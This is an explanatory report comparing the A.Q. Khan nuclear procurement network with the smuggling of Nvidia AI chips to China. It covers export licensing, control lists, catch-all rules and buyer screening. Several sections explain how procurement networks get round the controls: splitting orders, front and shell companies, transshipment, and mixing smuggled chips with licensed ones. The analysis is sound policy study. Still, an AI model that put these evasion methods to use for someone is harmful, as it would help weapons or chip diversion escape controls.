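# Illicit procurement networks from the A.Q. Khan network to GPU smuggling

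## Export controls, the Khan network and the AI chip trade in outline

An illicit procurement network is a chain of buyers, front companies, brokers and shippers that obtains goods for a customer whom a government has barred from buying them. One of the best known served the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, who from about 1975 bought uranium-enrichment equipment in Europe for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and later sold such equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His network was exposed in 2003 and 2004. A newer trade moves advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, to Chinese buyers who are not allowed to receive them without US permission. US prosecutors have brought a series of cases over this trade since 2025. The goods in both trades come from ordinary manufacturers and have lawful uses, so governments cannot simply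 ban them and rely on export controls instead.

### How an export licence works

An export control is a rule that certain goods, software or knowledge may leave a country, or change hands abroad, only with government permission. The US restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China is an example. The permission, called an export licence, covers a particular export to a particular recipient, such as a set number of vacuum pumps for a named laboratory. Many controls cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A vacuum valve, for example, can be used in a food-packing line or a uranium enrichment plant. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on dual-use goods and handles licence applications for them.

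The seller is the first to check whether an export needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction To Commerce Department Export Controls*, a brochure for new exporters that was last revised in 2010, reduces this check to four questions: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. To answer the first, the seller looks the item up on the control list, a published list of goods that may need a licence, usually defined by technical thresholds. Each entry has a code, and a chart shows which codes need a licence for which countries. The brochure's example is a polygraph, code 3A981, which needed a licence for Honduras but not for Iceland.

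The main threshold for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200, can get case-by-case review for export to China. For anything faster, officials start with a presumption of refusal.

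The seller next identifies the end user, the person or organisation that will use the goods, such as the company running a data centre rather than the distributor that placed the order. The seller also checks the names of the parties against government lists. A listing on one of these, the Entity List, can trigger a licence requirement even for goods that otherwise need none. If the deal needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS, whose staff examine the item, the destination, the end use and the reliability of each party, and often consult the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. The seller enters the licence number on the export documents and must keep the records for five years.

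A catch-all control closes some of the gaps in the list. It requires a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows, or has been told, that they are meant for a prohibited use. Even ordinary steel pipe needs a licence if the seller knows it is going into a nuclear weapons plant. BIS explains in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, that these rules depend on the seller's knowledge, and it tells firms to look for "red flags" in a transaction.

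Most US exports need no licence, so licensing officers never see most deals. The seller classifies the goods and decides whether to apply for a licence, and the shipper declares the contents to customs. A lie at any of these steps can leave the government with paperwork that looks complete. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in one Los Angeles case, the paperwork for shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore appeared valid when they left, because neither destination then required a licence.

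Once goods are abroad, US officials need help from foreign governments as well as from companies. They sought both in their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. According to the official chronology in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and sent agents to a site in Singapore with local law-enforcement officers that June. The Justice Department, which then took the lead, has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia in its public statement.

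### Terms for evasion and enforcement

The remaining terms describe how people get round a licence requirement and how officials respond.

- A front company buys in its own name to hide the real customer; a shell company is one with almost no business or assets. Prosecutors say that Janford Realtor of Tampa, Florida, bought Nvidia chips bound for China and had never completed a property deal.
- Order splitting means dividing a purchase by component, quantity, supplier or buyer so that no single order reveals the whole or needs a licence. A buyer might order a machine's motors from one firm and its casings from another.
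- Transshipment means sending goods through a third country, lawfully or to hide where they are going, as when a crate from Malaysia changes ships in Dubai on its way to Libya.
- Diversion means moving goods from the declared end user, use or place to a forbidden one. A server sold to a data centre in Malaysia that turns up in Shenzhen is a case of diversion.
- Post-shipment verification is an inspection, after delivery, of whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. BIS carried out about 1,000 checks on buyers in 2021, nine-tenths of them of this kind, according to CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.
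- Interdiction means stopping and searching or seizing a cargo on its way. In April 2003, as Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, records, German authorities intercepted a ship in the Suez Canal with aluminium tubing for North Korea.
- The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is a US-led arrangement, begun in 2003, under which states cooperate to stop shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. A member might search a suspect ship in its own port at another member's request.

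### Centrifuges and the Khan network

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors mostly run on uranium containing 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons designers want around 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed in a thin upright cylinder inside a vacuum casing. The spin pushes the slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235.

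A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly and handles only a trickle of gas. Engineers therefore pipe centrifuges together in cascades, with each stage feeding the next, and a weapons programme needs thousands of centrifuges. The parts have to survive years of spinning at extreme speed, so they need special metals and very precise machining. Laufer counts about 100 parts per centrifuge, so Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges implied about a million parts. Libya had little precision industry and could not make nearly that many itself, so its programme had to keep buying parts for years.

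Khan learned which companies supplied centrifuge parts while he was working in the Netherlands. In 1972 he joined a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, and in late 1974 he had 16 days of unsupervised access to German centrifuge designs that he was translating. Pakistan began buying components from Urenco's suppliers in August 1975, when a physicist at its embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch firm for inverters, which control centrifuge motors. That December Khan left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 supplier companies. By July 1976 he had his own laboratory, which first enriched uranium in April 1978.

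Laufer reports that in the mid-1980s Khan began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Khan began exporting equipment through the channels he had used to import it, as Lin also describes in *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*. Iran began receiving parts in about 1989 and Libya in 1997. Libya reportedly paid more than $100 million in all. Transfers to North Korea probably also began around 1997, perhaps in exchange for missile technology, but their dates and contents remain uncertain.

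In October 2003 the authorities stopped the *BBC China*, a German ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December and disclosed its foreign purchases. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf soon pardoned him, and the government put him under house arrest. The government maintained that Khan had acted without its knowledge.

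### AI servers and the chip trade

The chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. An AI server is a computer built around several GPUs, commonly eight, joined by fast links. It also contains ordinary processors, memory, network connections and heavy cooling. CNAS used a price of $40,000 a chip in its costings, which puts the eight GPUs alone at $320,000. Smugglers usually move whole servers, though some American cases involve loose chips.

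Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical settings as the model processes enormous amounts of text and other data. Training a leading model on a single chip would take centuries, so developers divide the calculation among many chips that continuously exchange results. In 2023 CNAS wrote that a frontier model took "thousands or even tens of thousands" of chips, and the largest sites have since passed 100,000. Fewer or older chips can do the same work, but more slowly and at greater cost.

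The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the aim of the US controls as limiting the computing power that China-based companies can get for frontier models, which have both military and civilian uses. CNAS was particularly worried that such models could help with biological or chemical weapons research or carry out cyberattacks autonomously.

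BIS issued its first broad controls on 7 October 2022 and revisited them a year later in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From November 2023 the licence requirement also covered companies outside China whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there, as the agency reaffirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A non-Chinese buyer in Malaysia or Singapore, however, needed no licence, and resale from there became the usual route. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds the same pattern in four American cases, in which a front company buys the goods, false papers name another customer, and a broker in Southeast Asia ships them on.

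EconoTimes had counted five US prosecutions with 14 defendants by December 2026. In the largest, prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, in March 2026 with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology. They allege that the scheme began around October 2023. One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia. On 19 November 2026, BIS extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, exempting buyers headquartered in the US.

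### How the two trades differ

Khan bought for one state and later sold to others. Lin quotes an aide to Musharraf as saying that "Khan had a complete blank check", and a government that wants a bomb will put up with high prices and long delays. The chip smugglers known so far look more like traders. CNAS judged in 2023 that independent entrepreneurs drove the business more than state-backed networks did, though it expected organised, large-scale efforts to follow. Traders have to make a profit, so enforcement that only raises costs should hinder chip smuggling more than it hindered the centrifuge trade. The distinction between state-backed buyers and traders is not fixed. China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026) reports that US lawmakers are asking about a Chinese businesswoman linked to Megaspeed, whom some accuse of ties to Beijing,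 and that China denies the espionage allegations.

The two trades differ even more in their supply. Khan could spread his orders over dozens of small engineering firms in several countries, few of which had reason to know what the finished machine was. If one refused, he could try another. A buyer of the best AI chips depends largely on a single designer, Nvidia, which can cut off a buyer everywhere at once, as when it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Enforcers can therefore question one very well-informed company, but that company makes its money by selling chips. *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (CBS News, 2026) reports that lawmakers and states are questioning whether Nvidia itself skirted the export rules. Nvidia also knows less about who ends up with its chips once distributors and server makers resell them.

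Chip controls also have a much weaker basis in international law than nuclear controls. Nearly every state, including Iran and Libya but not Pakistan, has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and since April 2004 a UN Security Council resolution has obliged all states to control exports of nuclear-weapons goods. No treaty supports the US chip rule. Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of some chip-making machines to China, but US partners and allies joined industry in protesting against a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, and BIS announced that May that it would not enforce it. The Chinese government calls the controls "economic coercion". The rule also changes with American policy. US officials had applied a presumption of denial to exports of the H200 to China, but in January 2026 the chip became eligible for licences case by case. Still, a strong norm did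 not guarantee firm action in Khan's day. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 over its enrichment plant, but imposed no meaningful sanctions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan strategically important.

Finally, a chip, unlike a centrifuge, does not have to reach its user. A Chinese company can train a model remotely on servers in a Malaysian data centre, whereas centrifuges running in Malaysia would have been no use to Libya unless someone shipped the uranium. The November 2026 rule is meant to cover remote use by requiring licences for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

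Export control enforcement follows the movement of goods. Officials decide which items and quantities need a licence, and then they and the seller screen the buyer for front companies and false end users. Officials also have to persuade third countries to police their own factories, ports and resellers. After delivery, inspectors check that the goods are still where the seller sent them. Customs officers and navies try to intercept cargoes on their way to a forbidden buyer, and investigators recruit informants and build cases for prosecutors. Finally, analysts estimate how much got through and how much it mattered.

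## Deciding which goods and quantities need a licence

A control list has to describe goods precisely enough for a seller or customs officer to tell whether a shipment needs a licence. In the 1970s, governments that exported nuclear equipment mostly described it by its purpose. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporting states within the Non-Proliferation Treaty, published its list in 1974. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), formed after India's nuclear test that year, published a similar one in 1978. Diplomats called these "trigger lists" because selling anything on them triggered a demand for international safeguards in the buyer's country. Both lists covered equipment "especially designed or prepared" for separating uranium isotopes. A complete centrifuge met that description, but a vacuum pump or motor drive that a factory might also order usually did not.

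Diplomats called such dual-use items "grey area" goods. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*, an introduction to declassified telegrams, Britain wanted to list them, but the NSG did not accept the idea for years.

Khan's buyers exploited this gap by ordering components separately. In late 1976 and early 1977 they asked Dutch firms for rotor discs, end pieces, vacuum valves, pumps and a machine for etching bearings, as well as one complete centrifuge for laboratory use. US Embassy The Hague's *US-Dutch Bilateral on Pakistan Nuclear Program* (1979) records that Dutch officials described these approaches to American visitors in February 1979 and said the firms had supplied nothing. The officials first assured the visitors that Dutch rules covered everything of concern, then admitted that there were grey areas. Their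 control list followed that of CoCom, a committee of Western allies that focused mainly on trade with the communist bloc rather than on centrifuges for Pakistan.

As governments tightened controls on parts, buyers turned increasingly to materials and to machine tools for making the parts at home. Purchases of parts and materials overlapped, since a Dutch company was already shipping steel tubes to Pakistan in 1976.

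### Frequency inverters from Britain

An inverter turns mains electricity into alternating current at a frequency the user chooses, which sets the speed of a motor. A simple two-pole motor can turn up to 3,000 times a minute on a 50-hertz mains supply and up to 60,000 times a minute at 1,000 hertz, which is fast enough for a centrifuge. Textile spinners use inverters too, according to a Washington Institute article by a journalist who reported on the Pakistani purchases in 1979.

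The British government learned in 1976 that Pakistan wanted inverters from Emerson Electric Industrial Controls, the Swindon branch of an American company, supposedly for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. Officials already suspected that the inverters were for a centrifuge plant, but they found no power in British law to prevent the export and did nothing to stop it. By March 1978 Emerson had received a second Pakistani inquiry with a slightly changed specification, and technical experts in London thought a centrifuge plant more likely than before. The British embassy in Washington asked the State Department whether the trigger list covered inverters. Locke (1978) answered in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan* that they might fall within "the spirit if not the letter" of the list. Locke also said the United States had no information that Pakistan was doing any centrifuge work,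 though by Laufer's chronology Pakistan enriched uranium for the first time seven days later.

In July 1978, Frank Allaun, a Labour member of parliament, publicly asked about inverters that a German company, TEAM, had bought for Pakistan. The energy secretary, Tony Benn, replied that equipment "specially designed" for a centrifuge installation had not needed a licence when TEAM bought the inverters but now did, according to Hansard, the official record of parliament (*HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W*).

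Benn's answer did not settle the case, because Emerson's inverters were arguably not specially designed for centrifuges. An assessment in the Foreign Office's files, summarised in the archive entry *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), found that the design's patented features were not specific to centrifuges. Pakistan also had similar inverters from an earlier contract, engineers trained to repair them, and enough information to have an ordinary electronics manufacturer make copies.

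A consignment from Emerson left Tilbury docks for Pakistan in August 1978, when the control on specially designed equipment was already in force. *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a reply in which the government described the consignment as a common power supply system for industrial and commercial use. A year later Allaun asked why the government had called the shipment irrelevant to Pakistan's weapons programme when it had since proved relevant. Cecil Parkinson, a trade minister in the new Conservative government, answered that he could not account for a decision by the previous administration, as Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1979 vol 970 c39W* (1979) records.

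Some people inside the British government opposed listing inverters. According to a letter summarised in *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023), inverters had many industrial uses, so licensing officers would need a great deal of information about each customer. Several countries also made them, and a refusal might only delay Pakistan while forcing British firms to break contracts. Emerson was refusing to give up an order for 12 large inverters worth £1.25 million, according to a press report in *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023).

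On 9 November 1978 Britain began to require a licence for any inverter with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 hertz. Licensing officers no longer had to decide what an inverter was for, because an engineer could measure its frequency range. In 1979 the government extended the rule to parts and sub-assemblies, as Hansard's *HC Deb 02 July 1979 vol 969 c431W* (1979) shows, so exporters could no longer avoid it by sending an inverter in pieces. Allaun said in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979) that by then a third of Emerson's total order had reached Pakistan and the rest was finished but still in the factory.

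The new rule also changed how the seller behaved. In 1980 Emerson itself told the Department of Energy about a possible new Pakistani order, according to *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023). Emerson had lost money on its contract with Weargate, the trading company in the earlier deal. It was willing to supply the goods but knew the sale would look bad if it became known.

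The letter-writer who expected only a delay was largely right. Britain asked other NSG members to control inverters too, and over the next three years the State Department sent about 300 more diplomatic protests about sales to Pakistan. West German officials considered their own controls "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought a good deal there. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later said tighter controls had delayed the enrichment programme by two years, according to the Wilson Center. The agency supported the policy it was judging, and nobody can know how fast Pakistan would have progressed without it. But a two-year delay would be a reasonable result for a rule introduced after part of the order had shipped.

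### Steel tubes from the Netherlands

The Dutch case involved tubes of maraging steel, an alloy strong enough for fast-spinning centrifuge parts. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), a history of the Dutch side of Khan's network, reports that Van Doorne Transmissie exported 6,200 of them to Pakistan between 2 November 1976 and 10 September 1979. Customs officers at Schiphol airport held another 300 on the last of those dates, though Van Doorne's manager dated the stop to 19 September. The total matches the 6,500 tubes mentioned in the Dutch government's own report on Khan.

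The government had not named the supplier, but a law student at Tilburg did so in a university newspaper in 1980, according to US Embassy The Hague's *The Khan Affair* (1980). The company replied that it had received the order through the Pakistani embassy in Bonn and had done everything openly. Its manager called the goods "very common tubes" that anyone could order anywhere, and said the company had noticed the need for a licence only when customs sent back the 300. But a company spokesman acknowledged that customs had found that the shipping document did not match the contents of the cases, and the economics ministry said Van Doorne had ignored both spoken and written warnings. Slijper writes, however, that the same ministry had known of the deal from the start and took no serious action before September 1979.

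A Dutch court acquitted the company in September 1984, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a website on the history of Dutch nuclear power. The judges held that the prosecution had not proved that the tubes had been developed specifically for centrifuges. Whether Pakistan might use them in centrifuges was a separate matter. Slijper reports that the management was convinced it would, but under the export law of the time, that belief did not make an otherwise unlisted tube a listed item.

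The buyers also split the work on the tubes, which Van Doorne probably made, between companies in two countries. Henk Slebos, a Dutch engineer who had studied with Khan in Delft and became one of his main suppliers, asked a former employer to treat such a tube with explosives and said that it was for centrifuges. The employer reported this to security officials in April 1977. Slebos then found a French company, Calorstat, to cut a groove inside the tubes. Two employees of the Dutch enrichment company UCN saw them by chance while visiting the French plant in February 1979 and learned that the order came from the Netherlands. Dutch intelligence established only in June that the end user was in Pakistan.

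After the affair, the Dutch government revised its rules. By June 1980 it was preparing a new list of nuclear items and planned to control printed matter and other technical documents, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 05 June 1980 vol 985 c782W* (1980). A decree, Staatsblad's *Achtste wijzigingsbesluit Uitvoerbesluit strategische goederen 1963* (1981), then replaced the whole annex of controlled goods.

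### Longer lists and their limits

Governments could respond to each purchase by adding the item to the control list. In 1984 the Zangger Committee specified which centrifuge parts its general wording covered. A longer list could work when both officials and companies paid attention to it. In 1985 the United States asked West Germany about Pakistani agents seeking aluminium tubes there. According to the State Department's *Export of Uranium Enrichment equipment to Pakistan* (1985), the German foreign ministry found that the goods had not left the country and that the firms knew they needed an export licence.

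Very ordinary goods were harder to regulate. In 1985 Slebos tried to export 10,000 chrome-steel balls 4 millimetres across, the size UCN used in its centrifuges. He described them as bicycle balls in his permit application. In early 1986 the Dutch economics ministry proposed listing steel balls between 2 and 6 millimetres wide above a certain quality, but the next change to the regulations left them out, for reasons Slijper could not establish. A licence requirement would also have affected everyone who exported steel balls for other machines.

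Officials can reduce that burden by limiting an entry to particular countries. In December 1992 a Dutch decree, published in Staatsblad (1992), required licences for certain glass-fibre laminates only if they were going to Pakistan, and for optical measuring benches only if they were going to Libya. A buyer can evade such an entry by giving an address in another country.

Buyers could also split a listed item into several shipments. In October 1983 Slebos sent a powerful American-made oscilloscope, an instrument for measuring fast electrical signals, from Schiphol towards the emirate of Sharjah. A Pakistani general had suggested that route because he expected trouble with a licence. Four boxes of related parts went straight to Rawalpindi with a different shipping company, and inspectors who opened only those would have found only accessories. Customs stopped the oscilloscope, allegedly by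 accident, though Slijper thinks it equally likely that the authorities were watching Slebos.

Even a correct refusal had little effect when another country sold the same goods. Dutch officials denied Slebos a permit in connection with a Japanese lathe for a fertiliser company in Rawalpindi, which they suspected of buying for the nuclear programme. His lawyer later argued in court that the company had bought two identical machines directly from Japan a few months after the refusal, without difficulty.

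The NSG finally agreed on a common dual-use list in 1992, after inspectors in Iraq had uncovered an enrichment programme built largely on imports of this kind. The list covers frequency changers (the British rule's term for inverters), maraging steel, precision machine tools and many other goods, and defines most of them by measurable properties. It makes it harder for a buyer to find a member country with no rule, but each government still decides on its own licences, and countries outside the group are not bound by it. Because the thresholds are published, a buyer can also order goods that fall just below them. A factory can often make do with a slightly weaker alloy or a less accurate lathe, though it will have to reject more parts.

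### Catch-all controls and proof of knowledge

With catch-all controls, officials don't have to foresee every useful item, but they must hear of a sale in time to require a licence for it. The Netherlands introduced its version, the ad hoc licence requirement, in 1996. In March 2004 the foreign minister, Bernard Bot, told parliament that the government had imposed about twenty such requirements, or two or three a year, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Karimi* (2004). This suggests that officials used the power only in exceptional cases, though the figure does not show how many suspicious exports they missed.

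If officials have not warned the exporter, prosecutors have to show what the exporter knew. The US definition of knowledge covers "an awareness of a high probability" as well as certainty, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Prosecutors may infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A seller therefore cannot rely on a buyer's signed promise when the delivery address, payment or specification suggests the promise is false. The law firm notes that recent enforcement cases have treated such promises as insufficient when there are red flags.

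Even so, knowledge is hard to prove. A valve maker may see only an order for valves, and buyers split orders so that suppliers see no more than that. Most dual-use goods have a plausible civilian explanation, and the evidence that contradicts it may be in Islamabad. Proof also gets harder with time. In 1980 a Dutch official told the US Embassy in The Hague that much of the Van Doorne case went back seven years, which made it difficult to show that the firm had knowingly shipped the tubes for nuclear use. But the ministry said it had warned the company in writing, and the managers believed that the tubes were for centrifuges. Under a catch-all rule, those facts would have been central to proving the charge.

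In December 2005 a court in Alkmaar convicted Slebos, two of his companies and a former employee of five unlicensed exports, according to Slijper (2005), in *Key Khan network middleman convicted*. The goods were graphite, bearings, pressure gauges, rubber sealing rings and an industrial chemical, and they went to an institute in Rawalpindi that observers widely believed to be the purchasing arm of Khan's laboratory. The court acquitted Slebos on another charge, which Arms Control Wonk's *Slebos Bottom Bearing Preforms* (2006) links to 10,000 unfinished centrifuge-bearing parts he had sent to the same institute in 2001.

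### Performance thresholds for AI chips

American officials define restricted AI chips by performance, much as the British defined inverters by frequency. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

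Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to stay below the licensing limits, which is lawful. The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia answered with the A800, which had the computing power of its restricted A100 but slower links. A year later BIS dropped the test of link speed and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Officials wanted to stop buyers from assembling many small chips, each below the TPP limit, into an equally powerful system. A chart in Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* places the A800 with the A100 among the chips that need a regular licence, and the H20, a newer Nvidia design, among those that need none.

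Nvidia's H20 had a TPP just under 2,400, where the next tier of BIS controls began. But it kept a large, fast memory, which makes a chip good at running finished AI models, as opposed to training them. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence for China, but a few months later the government began to allow sales again.

Under the January 2026 rule, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if it stays within the TPP limit, has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore cannot design a new chip solely for China and expect this easier treatment.

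### When a smuggled chip becomes licensable

The Bureau of Industry and Security attached many conditions to licences for the H200. The exporter must certify that US customers will not wait longer for their chips, and that production for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. A company may ship to China and Macau at most half as many chips of a given model as it ships to customers in the United States.

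The Chinese recipient has to screen its customers, including those who would use the chips remotely, and the exporter has to list remote users from China and several other countries. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves. The test checks the threshold by confirming that the chips are no faster than the application states, but it doesn't show where they will end up.

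Licensing some H200 sales to China makes smuggled chips harder to identify. While officials refused nearly all exports of the H200 to China, finding one in a Chinese data centre was strong evidence that somebody had broken the rules. Once some sales have licences, an investigator has to match the chip to a specific licence and consignee. A smuggler can mix illegal chips with legal ones, or show a customer a genuine licence that covers someone else's shipment.

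The route now matters as well as the chip, because only direct exports from the United States qualify. BIS kept its presumption of denial for H200s that a reseller in a third country, such as Singapore, wants to send on to China, and for sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. One of two identical servers in Shanghai might therefore be lawful and the other not, with only their shipping records to distinguish them.

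On the other hand, a legal supply should take business away from smugglers. A Chinese company that can buy an H200 with a warranty has less reason to pay a broker for one without. The effect depends on how many licences officials grant, and at first BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year. Companies with military links, and anyone who wants a faster chip, still have no lawful source. Officials may find it easier to concentrate on these buyers if ordinary commercial customers can buy legally. However, these buyers could also obtain chips from the legal market, because diversion inside China requires no further border crossing.

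### Finished chips and innocent parts

The comparison with centrifuges holds only in part, because a buyer cannot order an H100 in pieces from different suppliers. None of Khan's separate purchases had to look like a centrifuge, whereas an AI chip leaves the factory finished, with a model name and a known performance. The seller therefore knows what the product is, and a court does not need an expert to decide whether the chip was designed for computing.

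Chip smugglers split their purchases among several buyers and shipments so that each order looks like a reasonable purchase by a plausible customer, often a front company. The question for the seller then becomes who the buyer is, rather than what the part is for.

The nearest chip equivalent to Khan's innocent parts is a large number of weaker chips, each too slow to need a licence. A developer can link them together and accept higher costs for power, networking and programming. The performance density thresholds are meant to address this, but BIS cannot keep lowering them without eventually catching chips for video games and ordinary office servers. The British letter-writer raised the same objection to controlling inverters.

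### Quantity limits and related buyers

A rule can also exempt small quantities from licensing, to spare honest buyers the paperwork. The US rule of January 2025, which BIS later abandoned, did this for most countries, though not for China. Its exemption for low processing performance let each company receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. At about 15,800 TPP each, that was 1,700 H100s, which Burga valued at $42.5 million. The exemption set no limit on the total for each country.

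A smuggler who wanted 100,000 of these chips within a year would need 59 companies at 1,700 chips each. Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed lowering the cap to 200 in countries with a higher risk of diversion and keeping the 1,700 cap only for chips with approved security features. With a cap of 200, the smuggler would need 500 companies.

The stricter cap would force a smuggler to use many more companies, but companies are cheap. Burga notes that a smuggler can register a shell company online within hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 apiece, 59 companies would cost $295,000 and 500 would cost $2.5 million. The chips would cost $2.5 billion at Burga's valuation of $25,000 each, so even 500 companies would add only 0.1 per cent to the bill. The main burden would be running 500 companies, each with its own directors,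 bank accounts and delivery address, and each giving somebody another chance to make a mistake.

The total that a network can obtain is the cap multiplied by the number of companies that officials treat as separate buyers. A smuggler can raise that total by registering more companies, but much less easily if officials add up orders across related companies. Even under the looser cap, the network would have been entitled to only 1,700 chips if officials had traced all 59 companies to one owner, or 10,200 if they had sorted them into six unconnected groups. Under the stricter cap, it could still have obtained all 100,000 by registering more companies if officials had not added up the orders.

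Only someone who can see all the orders together can add them up. If the 59 companies spread their purchases evenly over ten distributors, no distributor would deal with more than six of them. Only Nvidia, the server makers or BIS could combine the records, and they would need the resellers to report the final customer. The January 2025 rule had a reporting threshold of 200 chips per shipment, so a company could have split its yearly 1,700 chips into nine deliveries, each below the threshold.

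Officials would also need a workable test for whether two buyers are related. A smuggler can defeat the obvious test, common ownership, by paying strangers to pose as owners. Hiding every shared director, address, bank account, freight agent and delivery site is harder, particularly when the chips have to end up in the same place.

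## Screening buyers for front companies and false end users

Officials cannot add up orders across related companies until someone has identified the buyers. Much of that work falls to sellers, who deal with a customer before any official does. A careful seller checks who owns a new customer, what business it is in and whether its premises exist. The seller then asks what the goods are for, whether the quantity makes sense, who is paying and where the goods will go.

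A seller works largely from documents that the customer supplies, since it cannot search the customer's office or demand bank records. It can, however, check those documents against each other. A false customer has to keep its name, address, bank and delivery instructions consistent, and mistakes in doing so have exposed several of the buyers described below.

### Owners and successor companies

The quickest check is to look for the customer's name on government lists, but this helps only after officials have identified the company and agreed to list it. By autumn 1986, US officials believed that a Pakistani firm, Multinational Inc., was a procurement agent for Khan's network. Pakistani agents were then trying to buy aluminium tubes in West Germany that would have suited his centrifuges. A German manufacturer could not have learned of the firm's suspected link to Khan from its name, and needed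 a warning from the German government.

Agencies may also disagree about a listing. According to *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (Estrada, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that his department, the State Department and two other agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by then, but a smaller seller who relied on the list would have had no reason to stop.

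Once BIS lists a company, the people behind it can set up another. In March 2020 the agency listed Pegasus General Trading, a company in the United Arab Emirates, for trying to obtain American goods for Pakistan's nuclear programme. On the same day it listed NESTACC, a Pakistani company that had been buying from Pegasus for years. Their customers had included Khan Research Laboratories, Khan's old organisation. *Sidestepping Sanctions*, a 2023 study by the Wisconsin Project, a Washington research group, traces their successors through trade data and company registers. A new Emirati supplier, Odyssey, got its business licence in May 2020, and BIS listed it in February 2022. A third supplier, Taantu, appeared the next month and sent more than 40 shipments to the network's main Pakistani buyer in the second half of that year. A seller who searched only the Entity List would have found nothing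 against Odyssey for 21 months after it was licensed, and still nothing against Taantu in June 2023.

A longer search would have revealed several links between the companies. One of Odyssey's shareholders was the registered manager of Pegasus. NESTACC shared an executive and an Islamabad office building with Genesis, which replaced it as the recipient. Although Taantu was an Emirati firm, its website used the same Pakistani internet address as the websites of three other companies in the network. The Wisconsin Project recommended that BIS focus on the individuals behind such companies, who could otherwise continue by registering new ones.

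Khan told the Egyptian newspaper *Al-Ahram* in 1999 that his programme had depended mainly on offshore front companies, including some in Japan and Singapore, according to exportcontrols.info, a collection of case studies by the Institute for Science and International Security. These companies bought the equipment and passed it on for a commission of 15 to 25 per cent. On a £1.25 million order, the price of the 12 inverters that Emerson refused to give up, that would have been roughly £190,000 to £310,000. Some of the companies were real trading firms that also did other business, so an ownership search could easily find nothing wrong with them.

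### Line of business and premises

The seller next considers whether the order fits the customer's business. BIS guidance to exporters gives the example of a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers.

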